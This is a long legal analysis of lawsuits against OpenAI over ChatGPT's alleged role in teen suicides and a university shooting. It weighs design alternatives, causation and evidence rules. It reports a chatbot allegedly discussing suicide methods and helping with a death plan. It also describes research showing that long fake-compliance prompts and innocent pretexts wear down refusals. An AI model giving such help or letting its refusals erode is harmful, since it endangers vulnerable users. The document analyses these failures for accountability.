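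On the night he died, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations, and according to the complaint, the moderation tool scored it at 0 percent for self-harm. The Raines present this as a failure of the product, and if the allegation is true, it plainly was. But the score also complicates their case, because a safeguard that relied on it to end the conversation would not have worked at the moment of greatest danger.

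The plaintiffs have two good replies. First, by April the system had months of earlier warnings, so a well-designed safeguard would not have depended on one photograph. Second, the chatbot's written answer that night indicated that the model had detected his plan, even though the separate classifier had missed it. A designer could therefore have the model itself end the conversation, with the classifier as a second check. That design differs somewhat from the one the 377 flags support, and an expert would have to show that the model detected such moments reliably.

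### The copyright comparison

Evidence that the defendant already uses a safeguard elsewhere helps a plaintiff, because a company cannot easily claim that it does not know how to do something it already does. A defendant can more easily distinguish a competitor's safeguard, since the competitor may have different engineers, customers and costs. If a saw maker fits guards to its bench saws, jurors will want to know why its hand-held saws have none. The evidence is weaker when the two uses differ. The maker might show, for example, that the same guard would block the user's view on a smaller saw.

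Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported the copyright argument on the day the Raines sued. Their complaint alleges that when users ask for song lyrics or film scripts, ChatGPT will refuse "and stop the conversation". The complaint's examples show only refusals, which leave the user free to type another request. In one, ChatGPT declines to give the full text of *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI, because it is under copyright. In another, Adam asked for a picture of a famous person, and ChatGPT refused and invited him to ask for something else.

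The Raines also rely on what OpenAI told a federal court about its post-training in June 2025, during copyright litigation. OpenAI said that the system "will stop" when an answer would carry a risk of harm. The rest of the quotation, "it won't provide an answer, even if it theoretically could", seems to describe refusing to answer rather than ending the chat. The hearing took place two months after Adam's death, so the Raines would also have to show that the statement was true of the product while he was using it.

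A request for the whole of a named book is also fairly easy to recognise. It is harder to tell whether a question about suicide comes from someone in danger, a nurse or a novelist, and the person in danger may pretend to be a novelist. Misjudging that question can do serious harm, whereas wrongly refusing to print some lyrics harms nobody.

The comparison still suggests that OpenAI could have made the model refuse Adam's requests for information about methods, though this would work only if the model kept refusing throughout a long conversation. It also bears on the company's priorities. According to the complaint, OpenAI's written rules for the model called for refusing requests for copyrighted material outright but only for "extra care" over suicide, a difference that a jury considering negligence could find hard to excuse.

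The National Law Review expects the industry to argue that a chatbot has no specific design choice for a plaintiff to correct. A company could cite Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and wrote in April 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. But OpenAI did not need to understand every word choice to teach its model to refuse requests for whole books. Ending a conversation automatically requires even less understanding, because it happens in the app.

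### Chatbots that can end a chat

Other chatbots are better evidence that closing a conversation was feasible. In February 2023, two years before Adam's death, Microsoft added a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. It sometimes ended a conversation with a message that it preferred not to continue, and the user had to start a new one. OpenAI would therefore struggle to argue that the mechanism was beyond the technology of the time.

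Anthropic introduced a similar feature in August 2025. It let two Claude models end a chat as a last resort when a user persisted with abusive or harmful requests, although the user could start a new one immediately. Anthropic added the feature mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. It also instructed the models not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of self-harm or of harming others. OpenAI's lawyers could point out that a competitor had built the mechanism and deliberately chosen not to use it with people in Adam's position.

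People who work on suicide prevention have reason to be wary of cutting someone off. John Draper and colleagues described the US national helpline's policy for callers at imminent risk in a 2015 article. Counsellors should stay engaged, work with the caller to reduce the danger, and send emergency services without the caller's agreement only as a last resort. There is also evidence that light contact can help. Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom reported in 2001 on a trial with former psychiatric patients who had refused further treatment. Those who received occasional short letters from staff had a lower suicide rate over the first two years than those who received none.

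That research concerns contact with people who are trying to keep the patient alive, so it offers little support for continuing a conversation that, if the Raines are right, was helping a boy plan his death. The jury should compare the chatbot as OpenAI sold it with a version that ends such conversations automatically. A skilled counsellor would probably be better than either version, but the jury does not have to choose between a counsellor and the automatic ending.

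Ending the conversation could still make things worse. Someone who has been confiding in a chatbot may experience it as another rejection. Users may also learn which words end the chat and avoid them, which would prevent the other safeguards from detecting warning signs. A person who moves to a service with weaker protection is no safer than before.

These dangers favour a gentler version, in which the app stops the ordinary conversation but could still offer to connect the user to a helpline and keep that offer open. A false alarm would then annoy a novelist and delay their work by a few minutes. This design lacks some of the simplicity that made a hard stop attractive to plead, but it is much closer to what crisis workers do. It would also fare better under section 2(b), which takes dangers to other users into account.

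### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

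OpenAI argues in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quotes "selective portions" of the chats that need more context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal. In December, OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. The full transcripts are important because a short quotation from months of conversation can mislead in favor of either side.

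The family does not seem able to dispute Adam's earlier illness, because their own complaint quotes a message in which he said he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI takes this history to suggest that he might have died even without ChatGPT, while the Raines take it to show that he was the sort of vulnerable user for whom the company should have designed its safeguards.

The 100 referrals also help both sides. They support OpenAI's case that it tried to direct him to help and that he did not take it up. But they show that the system had detected a danger and that repeating the same advice was not working. The complaint describes the referrals as perfunctory and says the chatbot would carry on with the subject afterwards. If OpenAI's number is close to 100, and each referral answered a different flagged message, more than 250 flagged messages received no referral. After the tenth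 or twentieth referral, a designer might reasonably conclude that a stronger response was needed.

OpenAI's more controversial defence is misuse. In its filing, which Futurism quotes from NBC News, OpenAI attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". TechSpot reports that the company pointed to its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. It also cited users' agreement not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Insurance Journal (2025).

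Edelson's argument is probably stronger. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse relieves a maker of strict liability only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and was therefore the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI had written rules about suicide for its model and had a classifier for self-harm, and companies do not usually build safeguards against a use they cannot foresee. The ban in its terms of service also shows that OpenAI expected some users to ask.

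The contract terms alone are also unlikely to defeat the strict liability claim. Since the 1960s the California Supreme Court has refused to let sellers use disclaimers to avoid strict liability for personal injuries. California also lets minors cancel most contracts. The user's own conduct may still matter, because a California jury can reduce the damages by the share of fault it assigns to the injured person, though few defence lawyers would want to ask jurors to assign a 16-year-old part of the blame for his own death.

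### Causation when the injury is suicide

Causation is a greater obstacle for the family than misuse, because in California they must prove it before OpenAI has to justify anything. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation. Under California law, the defect must have been a substantial factor in the harm but need not be the only cause, so Adam's earlier illness does not end the case. An existing condition that made the person more likely to be injured generally does not excuse the defendant.

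Courts traditionally saw suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. A California appeals court softened that rule in Tate v. Canonica (1960). If the defendant intended to cause serious mental distress, the family has to show only that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. If the defendant was merely negligent, the suicide still breaks the link when the person understood the act and could have resisted it, so the family must show that the person could not control the impulse.

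Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to distress Adam, so the stricter half of that rule could be a serious obstacle to the negligence claims. How the rule applies to strict liability is less clear, because Tate was not about a product. The Raines can argue that suicide was the very danger that made the design defective. A maker of pool fences cannot escape liability for a gap by pointing out that a toddler chose to climb through it. The analogy is imperfect because a teenager understands the danger far better than a toddler does.

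OpenAI may also cite Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988). The parents of a young man who died by suicide after counselling from pastors argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no such duty. OpenAI could argue that if pastors who knew the man personally did not have to step in, a chatbot does not have to either. The Raines can answer that the pastors were not selling a product, and that the Raines' complaint alleges ChatGPT contributed to their son's death as well as failing to prevent it.

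An automatic ending fits that answer fairly well. It would have cut off the alleged encouragement and instructions, and it would have given somebody a chance to help. The family would have to prove that Adam would probably not have died as he did if the chatbot had not continued the conversation, but they would not have to prove that closing the chat would have cured his illness.

OpenAI can reply that Adam Raine could have opened another chat, used a search engine or moved to a competitor. But there is some evidence that a determined person does not always find another way. Richard Seiden's 1978 study followed 515 people whom others had physically stopped during a suicide attempt. More than nine in ten had not gone on to die by suicide, which shows that a crisis can pass. Ending a chat, however, is a much weaker barrier than physically stopping someone.

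Whether the safeguard would satisfy a jury could therefore depend on when it ended the conversation. If the app had stopped discussing suicide with Adam in December, it might have prevented months of growing reliance. Ending the conversation in the last hour would have had to interrupt a plan already under way, and the 0 percent score makes it doubtful that the classifier would have triggered the safeguard. The family has its best case on causation if it proposes ending the conversation early and handing Adam off to somebody who could have reached him.

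### The coordinated California cases

No jury is close to hearing these arguments. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven other suits asked for a coordination proceeding, in which one California judge manages similar cases from different counties before trial. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the request on 3 February, which OpenAI had supported and the Raines had opposed. The order covered twelve cases, including the Raines'. Judge Stephen Murphy paused all twelve until a permanent judge took over and barred further argument in the meantime about whether the complaints stated valid claims.

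The Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts, then placed the cases in San Francisco as proceeding number 5431, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. They are now before Judge Ethan Schulman. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers and warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay". Microsoft is now also a defendant.

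Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon. His family spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Judge Schulman does not appear to have ruled on the pleadings or set a trial date.

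Coordinating the cases should help resolve whether safeguards were feasible, because OpenAI's records of what its classifiers could do, and when, matter to most of the plaintiffs. It cannot settle causation, which depends on each person's history and conversations. A single safeguard also would not address every complaint. Some plaintiffs are alive and say ChatGPT fed their delusions, and a classifier that looks for self-harm might have found nothing to flag in their chats.

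The main shared dispute is still whether ChatGPT is a product. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings. The Raines prepared for this by describing ChatGPT as a product "and/or product-like software". They can also rely on Judge Conway's distinction in Garcia, since ending a conversation automatically is a feature of the app.

Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service will also affect what evidence a jury may see. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit a teenager's use and receive alerts about possible distress, according to Insurance Journal. California, like the federal courts, bars using later improvements as proof of fault, but in Ault v. International Harvester (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the Raines could therefore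 use the later safeguards as evidence that the earlier design was defective. If it is a service and only negligence remains, they would have to offer that evidence for some purpose other than proving fault.

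## From GPT-4o to GPT-5: refusals that hold in long conversations

Ending conversations automatically would matter less if ChatGPT had kept refusing Adam's requests for information about methods. The Raines could therefore propose a model with better refusal persistence, which is how reliably a model keeps refusing dangerous requests over a long conversation. Users could keep talking to it about anything except methods. Because the change is made in post-training, the evidence for it is mostly test scores.

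OpenAI described this weakness on the day the Raines sued. In a blog post that the *First Amended Complaint* quotes, the company wrote that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example was a chatbot that points to a helpline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer its safeguards should have stopped. The post is a strong admission that the problem exists, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI knew about it before Adam's death, because the company wrote only that it had learned this "over time".

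### Why refusals weaken

A model's reply depends on all the text it is given. At the start of a conversation, that text is little more than the company's instructions and the user's request. After a thousand messages, the instructions are a tiny part of the text, and much of the rest is the model's own earlier replies. Because the model predicts what comes next, it tends to continue the pattern in that text. If it has already answered a mild question, it is more likely to answer a slightly more serious one.

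In April 2024, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4o, Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic measured this effect by filling a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions, then asking a harmful question. A handful of exchanges rarely got the model to answer, but a few hundred often did. Standard safety training raised the number of exchanges needed but did not remove the effect. These were deliberate attacks, unlike a teenager's months of conversation, but they show that a long record of compliance can make a model less likely to refuse.

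Signs of danger may also be spread over many messages. Someone might write about despair on Monday and ask a practical question on Thursday that would look harmless coming from anyone else. A user can also offer an innocent reason after a refusal. Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University found in 2025 that, given such a reason, several chatbots answered self-harm requests they had refused a few turns earlier.

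### Training, monitoring and switching models

The most direct remedy is to train the model on long conversations. If most post-training examples last only a few turns, the model never learns what to do at the three-hundredth. In multi-turn training, developers also score late replies, including those that follow a mistake by the assistant, so that the model learns to recover. This training costs more because long conversations take longer to produce and judge.

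It also requires agreement about what a good reply is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that more than 170 clinicians helped by writing model answers, rating replies or giving other advice. When clinicians rated the same replies, they agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A jury would probably hear the same disagreement from the experts on each side, though they should disagree less about instructions on methods than about tone.

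A classifier that reads the whole conversation can help without retraining the main model. In one of the Anthropic team's tests, screening and altering the prompt before the model saw it cut the attack's success rate from 61 percent to 2 percent. OpenAI has since extended the idea across separate chats. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they bear on a serious risk.

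OpenAI reported that its updates improved safe responses by 50 percent in tests of long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not give the starting score, so the rise could have been, for example, from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. OpenAI also found that, in ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and those written without them. This finding is more useful in court, because a company that has published it will find it hard to argue that the safeguard makes the product worse.

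The app can also switch models during a risky conversation. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send conversations to its reasoning models when it detected acute distress. These models work through a problem before they answer, and they followed safety rules more consistently in the company's tests. A month later, OpenAI was sending many of these conversations to the faster GPT-5 Instant instead.

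Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch happens "on a per-message basis" and is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). That seems a weakness, because a user who writes about dying and then asks an ordinary-looking question might get the careful model for the first message and the usual one for the next. A plaintiff would do better to propose that the careful model stay for the rest of the conversation. Some users would object, and Turley was responding to people unhappy about being moved off GPT-4o.

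The cost appears manageable. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose the careful model costs ten times as much per message, and the system wrongly switches nine messages for every one it switches correctly. It would send 0.5 percent of all messages to the careful model, and the total cost of running the service would rise by 4.5 percent. A jury could weigh that increase against the harm, much as it would weigh the price of a blade guard.

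### What the 73.5 percent score measures

The best-known figures on how well refusals persist come from the GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published on 7 August 2025 to report how it tested the model. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, the card shows that GPT-4o scored 100 percent when testers asked for self-harm instructions in a single prompt, but 73.5 percent in dialogues with several turns.

The complaint calls this a success rate for "identifying" such requests, which is slightly wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the score is the share of replies that contain nothing its policies forbid. A model could therefore pass without identifying the danger, or identify it and still fail by answering anyway. On the harder test, GPT-4o gave a forbidden reply in about 27 of every 100 dialogues.

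OpenAI chose those difficult dialogues because its models had come close to perfect scores on the older tests, which no longer showed any progress. It built the new set from real conversations, concentrating on cases that its existing models handled badly. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the test conversations as typically very long and "seeded with undesired behavior from past models", so the model often starts from a conversation that has already gone wrong.

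The test consists of conversations that earlier models handled badly, so a score of 73.5 percent does not mean that a model mishandles a quarter of ordinary conversations. This selection also slightly favors newer models, since they may be weak in different conversations. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, so it probably supplied many of the failures in the test. Part of any later model's lead over it may therefore come from how the test was built.

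The difference between the two scores still matters a great deal to someone who has many such conversations. Suppose a user has ten dialogues as hard as those in the test, and the result of one does not affect the others. A model that scores 73.5 percent has about a 5 percent chance of getting through all ten (0.735 to the tenth power), and so about a 95 percent chance of failing at least once. For a model that scores 98 percent, the chance of at least one failure is about 18 percent.

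Neither result measures the failure rate in ordinary use, because the test was designed to find failures and most people never have a conversation like these. Ten dialogues with the same person are also not independent, since whatever led a model to refuse or fail in one may well lead it to do the same in the next. If the ten results always matched, GPT-4o's chance of failure would stay at 26.5 percent however many dialogues the user had. For a real person, the chance of at least one failure in ten dialogues probably lies between that figure and 95 percent.

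OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of its 700 million weekly users, or about a million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Such conversations are a small share of the total, but a maker has to design for foreseeable users as well as typical ones.

The Raines argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o for long conversations but tested its safety almost entirely with single questions. If so, that is a good criticism. But OpenAI published the 73.5 percent figure four months after Adam's death, so it does not show that the company knew the figure while he was using the product. The family's better negligence argument is that OpenAI should have run such a test earlier, and Anthropic's April 2024 research would help support it.

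### Scores since GPT-4o

Later models have done better on the whole, though progress has been uneven. The scores below rate replies about self-harm, and a higher score means fewer forbidden replies.

| Source | Test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Requests for instructions | GPT-5 Instant, August version: 80.5%; October version: 89.0% |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Requests for instructions | GPT-5 Instant, August version: 85.8%; October version: 94.3%; GPT-5.1 Instant: 95.0% |
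| OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), August 2026 | Conversations with a simulated user | GPT-5.3 Instant: 81.6%; GPT-5.5 Instant, June version: 96.7%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 90.1% |

The first two rows show that scores from different cards aren't comparable. The same August version of GPT-5 Instant scored more than five points higher in November than in October because the test had changed. For the same reason, a lawyer would be wrong to compare GPT-4o's 73.5 percent with GPT-5.1's 95 percent. Comparisons within a row are sounder, and in both rows the October version scored 8.5 points higher than the August version.

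In the newer tests, OpenAI has a program play the user and respond to whatever the model writes, which is more realistic than a fixed script. But the tests score individual replies rather than whole conversations. A model that gives two dangerous replies out of twenty scores 90 percent, although most people would say the conversation had failed.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the model it replaced, and OpenAI called the drop on self-harm statistically significant. OpenAI also said it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users. A person harmed after that update could propose the June version as the alternative design. Its feasibility would hardly be disputed, since OpenAI had been running it in ChatGPT only weeks before. The company would have to show that the newer model's other benefits, such as far fewer factual errors, justified the change.

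OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported significant gains in handling conversations where no single message reveals the danger. The model was also less likely to refuse harmless requests, which weakens the argument that firmer refusals must make a model less useful.

Independent tests were less favorable. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same 120 prompts about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. It judged 52 of GPT-4o's answers harmful and 63 of GPT-5's. Researchers sent each prompt on its own through the developers' interface before the October update, so the results are weak evidence about long conversations in the app. In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory tested longer conversations by posing as teenagers on four leading chatbots. They found the chatbots handled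 short, explicit messages fairly well but did much worse as the conversations went on.

Clinicians who worked with OpenAI were more positive when they compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers. The company also put its latest models' reliability in long conversations at over 95 percent. OpenAI chose the cases and the standard, which is a reason for caution, but as a defendant it couldn't easily disown these figures.

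### Whether a later model proves earlier feasibility

A model that OpenAI released in October 2025 shows what was feasible by then. It is weaker evidence of what was feasible when Adam was using ChatGPT, and weaker still for May 2024, when GPT-4o came out. This time gap could decide a case in Texas, where the alternative design must have been feasible when the product left the maker's control.

The speed of the improvement helps close this gap. The August and October versions of GPT-5 are only seven weeks apart, so OpenAI improved its scores quickly once it concentrated on the problem. OpenAI can reply that the work began much earlier and that it had already spent a year consulting doctors about health questions.

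Plaintiffs have stronger evidence in tools that existed before April 2025. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. That December, it published the training method that it says makes these models follow safety rules more closely. It also had a classifier for self-harm. If that classifier was scoring Adam's messages as he wrote them, as the family alleges, then by January 2025 OpenAI had both a way to detect messages about self-harm and a more careful model to answer them. Sending flagged messages to that model would have been much easier than developing GPT-5.

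A jury may never hear about the later models, because Rule 407, the federal rule on later improvements, bars using them to prove negligence or a defect. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs. The plaintiff may still use the later models to contradict a witness, or to prove that the improvements were feasible if the company disputes that.

That condition gives the defence a choice. OpenAI could concede that a more persistent model was possible but argue that it was a bad trade-off at the time. Many judges would then exclude GPT-5's scores. If its experts instead testify that nobody knew how to make refusals last, the court can admit evidence of the October update. Arguing that a model is too poorly understood to correct would probably have the same effect.

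The rule also covers only changes made after the plaintiff's own injury, so someone harmed in December 2025 could rely freely on the October update, while the Raines could not. Several federal appeals courts have held that a test or investigation after an accident is not a repair. The 73.5 percent score measures the old product, so it has a good chance of being admitted even where evidence of the new model is not.

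California's exception for strict liability, from Ault v. International Harvester, is wider. The plaintiff blamed an accident on a vehicle's aluminium gearbox housing. The maker later switched to a stronger iron, and the trial judge let the jury hear about the change. The California Supreme Court approved, doubting that a company selling thousands of vehicles would leave a danger in place, and invite many more lawsuits, merely to keep evidence from one jury.

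That reasoning fits a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users at least as well. Ault helps the Raines because their case is in state court, where it applies. In federal court, most judges would apply Rule 407 even to a claim under California law. Ault only makes the evidence admissible, so OpenAI could still tell the jury that the October version depended on research nobody had done in 2024.

### The older refusal rule as the alternative design

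The Raines can avoid some of this argument by pointing to guidelines OpenAI had before Adam's death. They allege that the 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse outright when a user raised self-harm. They say OpenAI replaced this in May 2024 with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to quit the conversation, then loosened the rules again in February 2025. TIME reports that the February version introduced a list of disallowed content that did not include self-harm.

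The family is in effect claiming that the older rule was the reasonable alternative design. This choice is clever because OpenAI wrote the rule itself and could hardly call it impossible or expensive. The change also suggests a deliberate decision, which would help to prove negligence.

However, the February text is stricter than the allegation suggests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, still said that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In its example, a user asks about methods and the model declines, responds with sympathy and gives a helpline number. The example marks an answer that lists methods as a violation. The rules also said that in conversations about mental health the model "should never change or quit the conversation", so it was supposed to withhold the information and keep talking.

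If ChatGPT had obeyed those rules in Adam's last two months, he would not have received the answers that the complaint describes. The main failure was therefore probably in the model's behaviour, not the rules' wording. Over thousands of messages, the model might have stopped following a stricter rule too. To prove causation, the family would need evidence that a model trained on the 2022 rule kept refusing for longer. According to the complaint, ChatGPT began discussing methods in January 2025, so the February revision cannot explain how that started, although the May 2024 revision might.

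The complaint also says that the rules made refusal impossible, because they told the model to "assume best intentions" and forbade it to ask what a user intended. In the February text, that instruction appears under illicit behaviour and applies only when no other rule forbids an answer, so the complaint's argument is weak as a reading of the document. The complaint could still be right about the model's behaviour if the instruction's effect carries over to other subjects, and tests could settle whether it does.

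A return to flat refusal could leave people in distress with nobody to talk to. The family might do better to propose a model that reliably follows the rule OpenAI had in February 2025. OpenAI would then have to explain why following its own rule would have been unreasonable.

### Tracing a reply to a design choice

The objection that developers cannot explain a model's word choices is weak against a safeguard that automatically ends a conversation, but stronger against changes to post-training. OpenAI could argue that nobody can trace one reply to one design choice, because training adjusts billions of numbers together. If so, a plaintiff could not prove what the defect was or that it caused the harm.

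The objection that nobody can connect training with behaviour is accurate about single sentences, but developers can measure the effect of a training change by comparing versions of a model. Doctors similarly show that a drug causes an illness by comparing people who took it with people who did not, even when they don't understand the chemistry. OpenAI changed GPT-5's training, compared the August and October versions, and announced that the update had reduced bad replies. That announcement would make it hard for OpenAI to raise the objection in court.

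Courts can use group statistics to decide what caused one person's injury. In the Daubert litigation over a morning-sickness drug, a federal appeals court applying California law held in 1995 that plaintiffs who rely on statistics must show that the drug more than doubled the risk, because otherwise most of the injuries would have happened anyway. By the same reasoning, a safer model would have to remove more than half of the dangerous replies. The clinicians' figure of 52 percent is barely above that threshold. It counts every undesired answer, including many that endangered nobody, and another sample might have fallen below half.

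The objection is stronger in states that require a specific alternative. "Train the model better" is too vague to satisfy the Texas statute. A plaintiff's expert would have to name a method, such as scoring replies late in long dialogues, show that developers could have used it at the time, and estimate how much it would have reduced failures. This is difficult, but the expert would not have to explain why the chatbot produced a particular sentence.

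### Replaying the conversation

A replay test gives more specific evidence about an individual case than any average does. An expert gives another model the real conversation up to a disputed reply and records what that model writes next. Because a model's replies vary partly at random, the expert repeats this perhaps a hundred times. The expert does the same with the original model for comparison, and clinicians grade all the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

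Suppose the original model gives a forbidden reply in 60 of the 100 runs and the alternative does so in 4. A jury could reasonably conclude that the alternative would probably have refused at that point. The 60 failures would also show that the original reply was not a rare event. A sample this small leaves some doubt, since even a model with no failures in 100 runs might have a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. The expert should test every risky point in the conversation, because a lawyer who picks only the worst ones can make almost any model look bad.

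Courts accept reconstructions of car crashes if the conditions are substantially similar to those of the accident. For a chatbot, that means using the same model version, hidden instructions and stored memories. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times while Adam was using it, so his family would need the company's records, and probably its help, to run a fair test.

A replay also becomes less reliable the further it goes, because each of Adam's messages responded to something ChatGPT had written. If a firmer model had refused him in January, the conversations in March might never have happened, or he might have taken his questions elsewhere. A replay that starts in March therefore tests the new model on a history it would not have produced. That probably makes the new model look worse than it is, since the earlier bad replies make similar ones more likely. A simulated user could continue the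 conversation from January, but no program can show what Adam would have written.

Later models may also have an unfair advantage. The complaint, public since August 2025, quotes some of the most important exchanges. If a model's training data includes text published after that date, it may include those exchanges, and the developer could also have trained the model on similar cases. An expert can reduce this problem by using parts of the transcript that are not public, or a model that finished training before the lawsuit.

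Even a clear result would not isolate the effect of one design choice, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways. OpenAI could isolate it by retraining GPT-4o with only the long-conversation examples changed, but few plaintiffs could afford to. Replaying a classifier is much simpler because it normally gives the same text the same score. An expert could run a classifier that existed in January 2025 over the whole transcript and find the first message that would have triggered a switch to a more careful model for Adam.

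## The Habib and Florida State University suits: alerting someone who can help

A model that keeps refusing may keep dangerous information from a user, but nobody else learns that the user is in danger. Two newer sets of lawsuits raise the question of who should have been told. In *Habib*, a Lebanese family says ChatGPT neither ended a suicidal boy's conversation nor alerted anyone. In the Florida State University cases, survivors and relatives blame OpenAI for a shooting that they say ChatGPT helped plan.

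Mathias Habib was 15 and had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork and questions about faith. The San Francisco Focal reports that his family alleges the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. In late March 2026 he told it he was having suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should act on them. On 22 April he asked for help scheduling posts to appear after his death, and his family says it complied. He died that month.

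The suit, filed in October 2026, differs from the Raines' in two ways that help the family. Tech Justice Law, which represents them, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI can't point to an earlier illness as it did with Adam Raine. Mathias's conversations also took place after OpenAI introduced alerts to parents, so Rule 407 would not keep evidence of those alerts from a jury.

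The shooting at Florida State University killed two people on 17 April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, Tiru Chabba, filed her *Complaint* in federal court in May 2026 against OpenAI's companies and Phoenix Ikner, the man she accuses of the attack. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the shooter information about timing, location and weapons. Florida sued OpenAI in June, partly over the same attack, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Reese Gourley filed another suit in August, covered in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

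In September OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss one of these suits. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises two of its arguments: that it could not have known what the shooter planned, and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. The judge does not appear to have ruled. The first argument depends partly on technology, because a company whose staff read very few conversations relies mainly on software to learn what is in them.

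### From a flagged message to a warning

A crisis handoff begins with detection. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes classifiers, reasoning models and other tools that scan what users write and how they behave. When these tools flag a conversation, a trained reviewer considers it alongside the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass the case to colleagues who investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria.

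OpenAI's response depends on who is in danger. It notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. If the danger is to the user, ChatGPT suggests a helpline, and OpenAI does not automatically involve the police. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* attributes this policy to respect for users' privacy. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress.

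OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user can nominate another adult as their contact, who then has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team then reviews the case and aims to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message, with no quotations from the chat, saying that self-harm came up and that they should check in.

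### What OpenAI could do by each date

OpenAI's police referrals became widely known only after the Florida shooting. Apostol (2025), in *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, reported the company's acknowledgement of them on 1 September 2025. The procedure was already in use by June 2025, when OpenAI's software flagged an account belonging to the person who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A human reviewer considered both a ban and a referral to the police, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president.

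That was two months after the Florida attack. A jury could infer that much of the system already existed in April, particularly because in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, it said it used reviewers and automated tools to catch misuse. Older services had gone further. In 2017, Facebook began using software to find posts about suicide, and its staff could contact emergency services. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the programme had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people. But Facebook usually knows a user's name and friends, while a chatbot company may have little more than an email address.

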